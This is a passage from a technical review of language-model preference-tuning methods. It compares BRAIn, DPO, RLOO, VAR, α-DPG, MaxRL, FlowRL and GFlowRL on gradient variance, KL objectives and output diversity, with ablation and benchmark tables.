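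A method can also look better because it moves further from the SFT model. To check this, Pandey and colleagues varied the temperature, saved several checkpoints at each setting, and plotted average reward against KL(π||p0). BRAIn got a much higher reward than DPO-sft at the same divergence, and DPO-sft never reached BRAIn's highest rewards, however low its temperature. But DPO-sft was the only other method on the plot, and it differs from BRAIn in more than gradient noise. It does not use how much better one response is than another, and its samples always come from the SFT model.

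### Removing the self-normalisation

The strongest evidence for the variance explanation is an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to see what it contributes. Pandey and colleagues removed the self-normalisation from BRAIn's baseline, then the whole baseline.

| Version | TL;DR | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|
| BRAIn | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Baseline without self-normalisation | 61.4% | 59.1% |
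| No baseline | 61.1% | 58.3% |

Adding a baseline without self-normalisation therefore helped almost not at all. A second experiment on HH started from DPO-sft and added BRAIn's other features one at a time.

| Version | Training reward model | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-sft | 87.4% | 66.7% |
| Soft target weights instead of a certain winner | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| All 32 responses compared at once | 93.3% | 73.9% |
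| Proposal refreshed during training (BRAIn) | 95.4% | 74.4% |

As measured by the training reward model, the three additions together add 8 points, while self-normalisation adds 36. DPO-sft may start high because it is a special case of BRAIn and so already has this normalisation. If so, DPO accidentally avoided the problem that held back GDC.

The ablation does not isolate the effect of variance, because self-normalisation also changes the objective, from the forward KL to the self-normalised KL, and which responses receive negative weights. Without a baseline, every sampled response has a positive weight, and BRAIn's pool lets training reuse the same responses many times. Suppose the pool in the running example held one batch, A and D. Repeated training without a baseline would push the policy towards 11% A and 89% D, with no probability left for B and C. BRAIn's updates would stop once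 D was 0.8 times as likely as A. Smaller steps would not prevent this kind of overfitting, because the noise comes from the stored sample and stays the same at every step.

Averaging log-probabilities over tokens further complicates the comparison. If Pandey and colleagues did this throughout the weights, BRAIn's effective temperature was β/L for responses of L tokens, whereas a policy trained on samples from the SFT model without a baseline has a much softer target, with temperature β. If rewards under the SFT model were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reference answers had the same distribution, a policy that matched the target perfectly would beat the reference 76% of the time at β = 1 and almost every time at β = 1/40, which corresponds to a 40-token summary. A large gap in win rate could therefore appear without any difference in noise. Refreshing the proposal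 would gradually sharpen the softer target, so the difference in temperature can explain only part of the gap.

Token averaging also makes the middle row of the ablation harder to explain. An unnormalised baseline divided by the 32 responses gives exactly BRAIn's weights while the policy equals the proposal, and the two versions differ only once the policy moves away from it. With whole-response probabilities, they could diverge quickly. If the log-ratio varies by 0.1 per token, the median ratio after 500 tokens is 0.08, so the baseline nearly vanishes for most responses and a few very large ratios make up the average. That would be the kind of variance problem the paper describes. But the median would still be 0.82 after 40 tokens, and the drop on short Reddit summaries was about as large as on HH. With token averaging, the ratios would stay even closer to 1. Pandey and colleagues describe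 the ablated baseline only in words, so a difference in its scale could also explain the result.

The BRAIn paper measures gradient variance directly only in its test with normal distributions. Its closest equivalent on a language model is an experiment that varied the number of responses per prompt from 2 to 32. BRAIn's win rate on HH rose up to 8 responses and then levelled off, while DPO-sft kept improving slowly over the whole range. Going from 8 to 32 responses cuts the sampling noise within each prompt to roughly a quarter, so this noise no longer seems to have limited BRAIn's win rate beyond 8 responses.

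### Noise when training starts from a pretrained model

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, doubt that variance is much of a practical problem in preference tuning. In traditional reinforcement learning, the policy starts from random parameters, and one large, noisy update can ruin it. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, so destructive updates are much less likely. Reducing the variance further is then not worthwhile if it introduces bias.

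The experiments used PPO, which has a setting, λ, for trading variance against bias. At λ = 1, each update uses the reward that the full response received. At lower values, it relies more on a second network's prediction of that reward from part of the response, which is less noisy but can be wrong. With Llama-7B on HH, λ = 1 gave the highest reward, and the reward fell steadily as λ was lowered. PPO's clipping, which limits large changes in the policy, affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it did no harm.

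Ahmadian and colleagues then compared several methods, using GPT-4 to judge their responses against those in the dataset. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) draws k responses per prompt and sets each response's baseline to the average reward of the others. RAFT (Reward rAnked FineTuning) draws k responses and fine-tunes on the best.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
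| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RAFT, k = 2 | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

REINFORCE beat PPO in all three settings, although it is the noisier method in theory. Part of its lead on HH may be due to a poor PPO run, since PPO's replies with Llama averaged only 16 tokens, while those of RLOO at k = 4 averaged 61. RLOO, which samples from the policy and uses a simple baseline, also beat DPO, a contrastive method, in every setting.

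The results count against variance reduction that adds bias, but they don't show that baselines are useless, because REINFORCE and RLOO both use one. RLOO's advantage over REINFORCE suggests that a better baseline helps, though RLOO also had more responses per prompt. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute earlier reports of high variance, including one by Korbak and colleagues, to random or weak starting models. The GDC++ experiments by Korbak and colleagues did start from a pretrained model, but it was the smallest GPT-2.

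The argument is also hard to apply to distribution matching, because DPG's weights grow exponentially with the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy gradient's reward term never exceeds 1, but at β = 0.1 the largest DPG weight can be 22,000 times the smallest.

A good starting model does little to reduce this variance. Suppose again that rewards under the SFT model are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With the average reward as the baseline, the policy gradient's sample weights at the start of training have a standard deviation of 1 at every β. The effective fraction of a DPG batch is exp(−1/β²), which is 37% at β = 1, 1.8% at β = 0.5 and about one in nine million at β = 0.25. Even if pretraining makes nearly every sampled response fluent and sensible, one response can still have almost all the weight.

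Self-normalisation caps each weight at 1, which brings BRAIn closer to the conditions Ahmadian and colleagues studied. At a low β, one response in each group still gets nearly all the target weight, so the update resembles RAFT with a baseline. The finding that plain REINFORCE works well is little reason to expect the same of plain DPG.

However, uneven weights do not always produce noisier gradients. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) measured weight unevenness and gradient variance on four simulated robot-control tasks. Advantage-weighted regression, which gives better actions exponentially larger weights, had an effective sample size of 46% to 70% of the batch, the lowest of the methods tested. Its gradient variance was nearly the same as PPO's, at about 0.015. The weights were only about as uneven as those in the running example at β = 1, so the experiment cannot rule out noisier gradients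 at sharper targets. It does show that variance can be tracked throughout ordinary training. Making the same measurement for GDC++ and BRAIn on a language model would test the variance explanation directly.

### Training without negative weights

If BRAIn's baseline were valuable because it produces negative weights, a method with only positive weights should do badly. *RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a method, Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR). VAR starts from the forward KL and fine-tunes on existing responses, each weighted by exp(r/β)/Z(x), with no baseline.

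They avoid negative weights because a fixed negative weight makes the loss unbounded below, so training can keep reducing the loss by pushing the response's probability closer to zero. BRAIn avoids this problem because its weight on a response turns positive again once the policy makes that response too rare.

Du and colleagues trained ten Llama and Qwen models on about 8,500 preference examples and measured the average reward of their replies to HH prompts. VAR beat DPO on all ten when training began from the pretrained model, and on nine when it began from a fine-tuned one.

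| Model | DPO, from pretrained | VAR, from pretrained | DPO, from SFT | VAR, from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 45.7 | 57.4 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5 | 62.1 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.4 | 68.0 | 61.8 | 67.7 |

The reward model that produced these scores also supplied VAR's training weights, which DPO did not use. GPT-4o's verdicts mostly agreed with the reward model's scores. Results on two tests of general conversation were mixed. DPO scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 (8.7% against 8.3%, adjusted for length), and VAR scored higher on Arena-Hard (10.8% against 8.6%).

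VAR also scored close to GRPO, which samples new responses throughout training. With Qwen2.5 3B, GRPO scored 68.2 and VAR 67.3. With Llama 3.2 3B, GRPO scored 60.3 and VAR 61.5. This GRPO run was probably weak, because DPO had reached 69.0 starting from a fine-tuned version of the same Llama model.

Positive weights can therefore produce good models, but it is less clear that VAR's good results come from its particular weights. VAR estimates Z(x) by averaging exp(r/β) p0(y|x) over the responses in the batch, where p0(y|x) is the reference model's probability of response y given x. The other responses answer different prompts, so they will usually be very improbable given x and poorly rewarded, and the response's own term dominates the average. The reward then cancels, and the weight is roughly the batch size divided by p0(y|x).

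The choice of responses may matter more than their weights. For their tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, Du and colleagues gave VAR only the highest-scored of the four responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. This selection had already removed the bad responses that a negative weight would push down. Estimating Z(x) properly, from responses sampled for each prompt, gave almost the same average score on these tests (68.3 instead of 68.4). One would expect this if the scores depended mostly on the selection and little on the weights.

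RAFT and RLOO offer a cleaner comparison, because both draw fresh responses from the policy and use the same reward model. RAFT trains only on the best response, while RLOO also lowers the probability of the worse ones. RLOO led by an average of 5.2 points across the three settings of Ahmadian and colleagues with two responses per prompt, and by 2.4 with four. Negative weights helped, but by far less than the 34 to 37 points that BRAIn lost without its baseline.

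The difference may come from how selective the positive weights are. RAFT gives all its weight to one response, while BRAIn's target weights at β = 1 can be spread over a dozen or more of the 32 responses, many of them mediocre. Without a baseline, training on any of these responses makes it more likely. A baseline matters most when training includes responses that the policy should produce less often.

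### Other reasons for low uptake

Even if self-normalisation fixed a real problem, variance may not be why developers passed over distribution matching. Before DPO appeared in 2023, the published GDC experiments had mostly tested small models on constraints such as including a particular word, so chatbot developers had little evidence about how distribution matching would perform on human preferences.

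The most obvious extra work in BRAIn is sampling. Its full schedule has 40 rounds of new responses, while DPO can train on a fixed dataset. As a rough indication of the difference, Du and colleagues report that one pass through the training data for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model took about 32 minutes with DPO and just over three hours with GRPO. But BRAIn can do well without new samples during training. In the second experiment above, the version that drew all its responses from the SFT model reached 73.9% under Mixtral, and those responses could have been generated before training. Refreshing the proposal added half a point, which is within the margin of error.

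The reward model is harder to avoid, because BRAIn needs a reward score for every response. With Mixtral as the judge, DPO-sft did no better than DPO on either task, even though it used a reward model and 32 samples per prompt. A team that tried DPO-sft as a step from DPO towards BRAIn would have had little encouragement to continue.

Simplicity matters more when methods perform similarly. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared tuning methods on models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average score was 6.45 with DPO, 6.36 with GRPO and 6.23 with PPO, compared with 6.33 before tuning. For Qwen3-4B, DPO and GRPO scored within 0.04 points of each other. ORPO reduced the Llama model's score to 2.12, so a bad choice can still hurt performance. But a developer with a working DPO pipeline would have had little reason to expect much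 from replacing it. BRAIn's 4 to 7 points over DPO under Mixtral are larger than most of these differences, though they come from a different kind of test.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset paper from NVIDIA, proposes SteerLM 2.0, which, like BRAIn, combines normalised importance weights with a normalised baseline to reduce variance. IBM, where Pandey and colleagues developed BRAIn, used the method for its Granite 3.0 models in 2024, alongside PPO and fine-tuning on the best of 64 samples, and found that combining the three worked better than any one alone.

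IBM has since switched to GRPO. According to *Granite 4.1 LLMs*, its newer models use GRPO for every stage of reinforcement learning, with 16 responses per prompt. One stage, which trains on general chat with a reward model, raised AlpacaEval scores by about 19 points on average. The need for sampling and a reward model may explain why developers preferred DPO to BRAIn in 2024, but it can't explain IBM's choice of GRPO, which also requires both. GRPO's practical advantage was that IBM could use the same algorithm to train chat, mathematics and other skills.

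## Clipping, group averages and log-ratio losses

A program can often check answers to mathematics and programming tasks, so a developer can reward correct responses with 1 and wrong ones with 0. For this kind of reward, the obvious target for distribution matching is the SFT model restricted to its correct answers. Since 2025 researchers have trained models of 7 billion parameters and more this way, controlling the noise by capping the weights, averaging over a group of responses to the same prompt, or replacing ratios with their logarithms.

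### The target when a program checks the answer

Let v(y,x) be 1 if response y is correct and 0 otherwise. The target is

p*(y|x) = p0(y|x) v(y,x) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is now the share of the SFT model's responses that are correct. This is GDC's pointwise constraint with a checker in place of a required word. Suppose C and D are the correct responses in the running example. Then Z is 0.20, and the target gives C 75% and D 25%, the same three-to-one ratio as under the SFT model. The usual target, p0 exp(v/β)/Z, approaches this one as β falls to zero.

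At the start of training, the ratio p*/π is 1/Z for every correct response and zero for every wrong one. Correct responses to the same prompt now count equally, but those to harder prompts still count far more than those to easier ones. The ratio is 5 in the example and 1,000 on a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts.

### From f-DPG to α-DPG

Go and colleagues introduced f-DPG in 2023, in their paper on f-divergence minimisation, to let DPG minimise divergences other than the forward KL. An f-divergence averages a convex function f of the ratio π/p* over the target, with f(1) = 0 and an extra term for responses that the target excludes. Its update is

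E_π[(−f′(π/p*) − b) ∇log π],

where f′ is the derivative of f and b is a baseline. Choosing f(t) = t − 1 − log t gives the forward KL and the weight p*/π − 1, which is the GDC++ weight divided by Z. Choosing f(t) = t log t − t + 1 gives the reverse KL and the weight log(p*/π).

Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of divergences that runs from the forward KL at α = 0 to the reverse KL at α = 1. Their method, α-DPG, gives each response the weight

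min((p*/π)^(1−α) − 1, 10),

which they call a pseudo-reward because it depends on the policy. A wrong answer always gets −1. The table shows the weight of a correct answer before the cap.

| α | Ratio p*/π of 5 | Ratio p*/π of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 999 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 177 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 31 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.007 |

When α is near 1, a correct answer's weight exceeds a wrong answer's by almost exactly 1, regardless of the ratio. After subtracting a baseline, the update is nearly the same as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for correct answers. At α = 0, correct answers to hard problems get far more weight, and the weights can be very noisy.

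The baseline is a leave-one-out average, as in RLOO. GRPO instead subtracts the mean of the whole group, including the response itself. The two differ only in scale, since for n responses

w_i − (mean of the others) = n/(n − 1) × (w_i − mean of all).

If one of four sampled answers is correct, the leave-one-out weights are 1 for the correct answer and −1/3 for each wrong one, while the group-mean weights are 0.75 and −0.25. The group mean is biased, as Kruszewski and colleagues note, but with a fixed group size a larger learning rate compensates. Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which does change the balance between problems by enlarging the weights on those the policy almost always or almost never solves.

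α-DPG also needs Z(x), which it estimates as the average of P/π over the four responses sampled for each problem, with a floor of 0.0001. Using the same four responses has a consequence that links the method to BRAIn. The ratio p*/π for a response is then its own P/π divided by the average of four such numbers, so it cannot exceed 4. Working through the formulas at α = 0 gives BRAIn's on-policy update multiplied by 4/3. The in-batch estimate has self-normalised the weights.

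By these formulas, the ratio should never exceed the cap of 10. Yet Kruszewski and colleagues report that without the cap, α-DPG is unstable for small values of α, such as 0.5 or less. Their implementation may compute the policy's probabilities at different times for the ratio and for Z, which would allow larger ratios. They chose the cap over GDC's rule for replacing the proposal because that rule requires a second copy of the model in memory. They also tried estimating Z(x) in advance from 128 responses of the SFT model, where the ratio can exceed the cap, and saw no clear improvement.

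### Precision and coverage in theorem proving

The experiments used Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs automatically. Kruszewski and colleagues started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, and took 10,000 solvable problems from a public collection, keeping 200 for testing. Each of the 200 training steps used 128 problems, with four attempted proofs per problem. They then sampled 256 proofs for every test problem. Pass@1 is the average share of correct proofs, and pass@256 is the share of problems with at least one correct proof among the 256.

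| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, KL penalty of 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

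GRPO raised the single-attempt success rate by about 15 points but left 11 more of the 200 problems without any correct proof. On one problem it produced the same proof in all 16 attempts. Setting α to 0.999 gave much the same result, and lowering α reduced single-attempt accuracy but increased coverage.

The coverage figures are coarse because each problem counts for half a percentage point. The model with α = 0.25 leads the SFT model by four problems. Pass@256 also varies erratically between neighbouring settings, with 86.0% at α = 0.96 and 81.5% at α = 0.97. The overall trade-off is clear, but the exact position of any one run is uncertain.

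A formula that Kruszewski and colleagues prove accounts for the trade-off. If s is the policy's share of correct answers and π′ is its distribution over those answers alone, then

D_α(π, p*) = (1 − s^α) / (α(1 − α)) + s^α D_α(π′, p*).

The first term penalises wrong answers, and the second penalises wrong proportions among the correct ones. As α approaches 1, the first term grows without limit unless s is 1, so accuracy is almost all that matters. At α = 0, the formula reduces to the identity used earlier for GDC. Suppose that, in the running example, one policy is correct 90% of the time and keeps C and D in their proper ratio, while another is correct 99% of the time but never answers D. The diverse policy is closer to the target when α is below 0.75, and the narrow one is closer when α is above 0.75.

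The experiments are weaker evidence that reverse KL itself causes the loss of diversity. The GRPO run had no KL penalty, so all policies that always answer correctly score the same under its objective, and it differs from α-DPG in its target as well as its divergence. The run with a penalty of 0.1 is a fairer comparison. If the penalty works as it does in J, then on a problem that the SFT model solves 10% of the time, the target is 99.96% correct, and the method minimises the reverse KL to it. This run ended within about a point of α = 0 on both measures.

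Low values of α might preserve coverage because the forward KL has a better optimum for a limited network, or because training takes a different path. Kruszewski and colleagues propose testing this by raising α gradually during training, but they have not run the test. If the final model kept more coverage than one trained at high α throughout, that would show that the path matters.

### Why reverse KL can favour a few answers

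Dymetman, a co-author of the Lean study, gives a more general argument for why KL-penalised training on binary rewards narrows the policy. For any two policies π and π′,

KL(π||p*) − KL(π′||p*) = [KL(π||p0) − KL(π′||p0)] − (1/β)[s(π) − s(π′)],

where p* is the usual target at temperature β and s(π) is the policy's accuracy. The first bracket does not depend on β, while the second is multiplied by 1/β. At a low enough β, any advantage in accuracy outweighs any difference in distance from the SFT model. Of the two policies just described, the narrow one has 9 points more accuracy but is 0.68 further from the SFT model, so J ranks it higher once β falls below 0.13.

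This would do no harm if the policy could reach the target, because the target is the best policy. Dymetman argues that real networks often cannot reach it, because they would have to get the proportions right at every point where correct answers diverge. Repeating one memorised answer is easy, so the most accurate policies within reach tend to be narrow. He presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

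His illustration has 27 possible sequences of three tokens, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The policy's distribution over the third token depends only on the second, so it cannot represent the target. He computed all gradients exactly. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on three of the nine correct sequences, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one.

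The forward KL kept the variety, but the best policy under that divergence was correct only 39% of the time, compared with about 35% for the original model. When the network cannot represent the target, covering every correct answer can mean producing many wrong ones.

In a variant of the experiment, the policy could represent the target and was trained with exact gradients, starting from the original model. At low β it still became nearly deterministic, because accuracy rose so steeply at first that training reached a narrow solution before it could approach the target. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the problem. Loss of diversity can therefore occur without gradient noise, although accumulated noise may add to it in practice.

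Dymetman also recommends choosing the desired accuracy and working out β from it. A target of 90% requires a β of 0.23 if the original model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. With a single β for all prompts, the target accuracy therefore varies from prompt to prompt.

### MaxRL and the policy's own correct answers

MaxRL, which Tajwar and colleagues proposed in 2026, maximises the logarithm of the policy's accuracy on each problem. Huang and colleagues prove that this too is a form of forward-KL matching, with the policy's own correct answers as the target. Let π⁺ be the policy restricted to correct answers and s its accuracy. On those answers π = s π⁺, so log(π⁺/π) is −log s for each of them, and

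−KL(π⁺||π) = log s.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the accuracy s, which is a first-order approximation to maximising log s. The expansion is log s = −(1 − s) − (1 − s)²/2 − …, and its first term is s − 1. On a single problem, the gradients of the two objectives point in the same direction, but the gradient of log s is the gradient of s divided by s, so problems with lower accuracy get more weight. The multiplier is 100 for a problem with 1% accuracy and 2 for one with 50% accuracy.

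At the first step π⁺ is the same as DPG's target, so MaxRL and forward-KL DPG have the same expected update, but their updates later differ. Suppose the policy has drifted to answering C 90% of the time and D 10%, although the SFT model's ratio was three to one. Since every answer is right, neither MaxRL nor GRPO without a penalty corrects this drift. For a group of C, C, C and D, α-DPG with α = 0 gives D a weight of +1.33 and each C a weight of −0.44, which moves the policy back towards the original ratio.

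Applying the large multiplier on hard problems to each sample would make the updates very noisy. A simple alternative is to average the scores of the correct responses in each group and skip groups that have none. With n responses, the expected update is 1 − (1 − s)^n times the gradient of log s. For 16 responses and 1% accuracy, the effective multiplier is about 15 instead of 100. As with BRAIn, dividing by a quantity computed from the same batch limits the noise but also slows learning from rare successes.

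### Weights that are logarithms

At the target, log(π/p0) − r/β equals −log Z(x) for every response. This suggests training the policy with a squared loss:

(log Z(x) + log(π(y|x)/p0(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β)².

This loss, called trajectory balance, comes from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to construct objects such as molecules with probability proportional to a reward. It is zero for all responses only when the policy equals p*, regardless of the proposal distribution used to draw samples.

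Up to a factor of 2, the update weights each response by r/β − log(π/p0) − log Z, which equals log(p*/π). These are the weights at the start of training in the original example, where the four responses have different rewards and β is 1.

| Response | p*/π − 1 | log(p*/π) |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.52 | −0.74 |
| B | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| C | +0.90 | +0.64 |
| D | +2.81 | +1.34 |

The noise ratio is 2.0, compared with 5.4 for GDC++. If D has a probability of one in a thousand and a P/q of 400, its log weight is 5.2 and the noise ratio is 1.6, compared with 350 for GDC++. But the expected push on D's logit is then 0.006, compared with 0.182 under the forward KL. Like DPO, the logarithm removes most of the noise by removing most of the learning about D.

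On fresh samples from the policy, log Z acts only as a baseline, and trajectory balance follows the gradient of the reverse KL, as KL-penalised reinforcement learning does. The squared loss is therefore a different way of estimating the same update and does not by itself make the policy more diverse.

### FlowRL and its learned partition function

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, applied trajectory balance to long reasoning. A small three-layer network, trained alongside the policy, predicts log Z(x) from the prompt. They made three further changes to the loss:

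- They standardise the rewards within each group of eight responses, to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and multiply them by 15, which corresponds to a temperature of 1/15.
- They divide the log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, because the sum over up to 8,000 tokens made gradients explode.
- They multiply the loss by a clipped importance weight to correct for responses from a slightly older policy.

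The importance weight turned out to matter a great deal. Without it, average accuracy on six mathematics tests fell from 35.6% to 26.7%.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GFlowRL* that the learned partition function is the method's weak point. The policy starts out well trained and needs only a few hundred updates, but the small network that estimates the partition function starts from random parameters and has to learn a difficult quantity in the same number of updates. When the researchers replaced the network's output with random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy was 36.2%, compared with 35.6% for the learned version.

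This is expected of a baseline, and the random numbers add little noise here. The standardised rewards, multiplied by 15, have a standard deviation of 15, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 adds less than half a percent to their variance. Standardising had also subtracted the group's mean reward, so there was little left for log Z to subtract. With the 32-billion-parameter model, however, random numbers did worse than the learned function (44.7% against 48.4%), so the function was useful in at least that case.

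A large error in the estimate of log Z does much more damage. In the running example, an error of 10 would raise the variance of the update from 0.19 to about 64. Liu and colleagues examined the public log of a FlowRL run and found that 55 of its 421 steps had gradient norms above a million. The median across all steps was about 1,100, while GRPO's norms averaged 0.24. Their settings also rescale gradients with a norm above 1.0, which keeps a single step from destroying the model but cannot correct a step in the wrong direction. The rescaling may be why FlowRL could still reach good accuracy at 7 billion parameters, but FlowRL failed to converge on two larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

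### What the group average estimates

GFlowRL drops the extra network and replaces log Z(x) with an average over the G responses already sampled for the prompt:

ẑ(x) = (1/G) Σ_i [r(x,y_i)/β − log(π(y_i|x)/p0(y_i|x))].

Liu and colleagues describe this as a Monte Carlo estimate of log Z. Its expected value is the average under the policy of r/β − log(π/p0), which is J/β. Since J = β log Z − β KL(π||p*),

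E[ẑ(x)] = log Z(x) − KL(π||p*).

The average therefore underestimates log Z until the policy reaches the target, and taking more samples does not help. In the example, the average starts at 0.520, while log Z is 0.742. Their proof establishes equality only at the optimum.

As a baseline, though, the average works well. Substituting it into the loss gives each response, again up to a factor of 2, the weight

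[r/β − log(π/p0)] − [the group's mean of the same quantity].

This is REINFORCE on the KL-penalised reward with a group-mean baseline. At the start of training in the example, the exact log Z would be a slightly better baseline, with a noise ratio of 2.0 compared with 2.5 for the expected group average. The group average is more useful at the end of training, because once the policy equals p*, the bracketed quantity is log Z for every response and all the weights are zero in every batch. BRAIn also gets zero weights at that point, using self-normalised ratios.

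With two responses per prompt, the squared loss also turns into a contrastive one. Choosing the value of log Z that minimises the loss for the pair leaves, up to a constant factor,

(log(π(y1|x)/p0(y1|x)) − log(π(y2|x)/p0(y2|x)) − (r1 − r2)/β)².

This is IPO's loss with the fixed gap replaced by the difference in reward. For larger groups, the corresponding loss is the variance of log(π/p0) − r/β within the group. Image-generation researchers have applied related ideas to diffusion models, which produce an output by removing noise in many small steps. Variance Minimisation Policy Optimisation (VMPO) minimises the variance of log importance weights. Distribution Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO) trains diffusion models that generate text, using weighted cross-entropy with a baseline subtracted from the weights.

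Liu and colleagues report that a variance loss barely improved on the untrained model in their setting. On fresh samples, it has the same gradient as their own loss, apart from the extra steps they add. Those steps must therefore account for much of their method's advantage. The most important is probably a cap on the residual, the quantity that the loss squares. Removing the cap lowered GFlowRL's average accuracy from 40.9% to 37.0% and raised the mean gradient norm from 0.10 to 0.60.

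Dividing the log-ratio by the response's length sharpens the target, as token averaging can in BRAIn. For responses of L tokens, the effective temperature is β/L, so Liu and colleagues' default temperature of 1/8 becomes 1/8,000 for responses of 1,000 tokens. This sharpening occurs even when all responses in a group have the same length, although Liu and colleagues call the distortion mild because lengths vary little within a group. At such a low temperature, the penalty for moving away from the SFT model is tiny next to the reward, and the update is close to plain REINFORCE with a group mean. Their test of different temperatures is consistent with this, since accuracy after 100 steps stayed between 36.4% and 38.2% as 1/β rose from 1 to 15.

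### Results on mathematics and code

The mathematics rows give average accuracy over six tests, with 16 answers sampled per question. The code rows are for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Codeforces is a programming contest site whose ratings work like those in chess.

| Model or test | Before training | GRPO | PPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 35.6% | 40.9% |
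| Maths, Qwen2.5-32B | 22.7% | 38.3% | 43.3% | 48.4% | 50.4% |
| Maths, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.5% | 75.8% | – | did not converge | 78.3% |
| Maths, Qwen3-235B-A22B | 81.3% | 82.4% | – | did not converge | 83.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 30.7% | 32.8% | 35.1% | 37.4% | 38.6% |
| HumanEval+ | 80.9% | 80.1% | 82.3% | 83.3% | 84.9% |
| Codeforces rating | 887 | 1,314 | 1,403 | 1,549 | 1,646 |

GFlowRL has the highest score in every row. The 235-billion-parameter run used 30 training steps, compared with 100 for GRPO, because computing time was limited. A 14-billion-parameter version reached a Codeforces rating of 2,048 after 400 steps. DeepCoder, trained from the same starting model with an improved form of GRPO, reached 1,936 after 600 steps.

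The table's comparisons are not entirely like for like. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the GRPO, PPO and FlowRL scores are identical to those Zhu and colleagues had already published. Those GRPO and FlowRL runs drew eight responses per prompt, whereas GFlowRL drew 16, and the two papers list different sampling settings for their tests. These differences could account for some of GFlowRL's five-point lead over FlowRL. The GRPO runs may also have been weak. On Qwen2.5-32B, GRPO lowered accuracy on one of the six tests, Minerva, from 27.0% to 18.9%, and PPO beat it by five points on average.

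FlowRL's advantage is also uneven across tests. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored ten points higher than GRPO on MATH-500 but ten points lower on problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions.

Both teams measured diversity by asking a language model to compare solutions to the same problem. Liu and colleagues report scores of 1.2 for GRPO, 2.6 for FlowRL and 3.9 for GFlowRL on a scale from 1 to 5. Distribution matching does not obviously explain so large a gap, given how little the length-normalised penalty restrains the policy. Coverage differed less. The share of LiveCodeBench problems solved at least once in 16 attempts was 49.5% before training, 52.3% with GRPO, 56.3% with FlowRL and 58.1% with GFlowRL. GRPO did not reduce coverage there as it had in the Lean experiments, although 16 attempts are too few to reveal the loss of very rare solutions.
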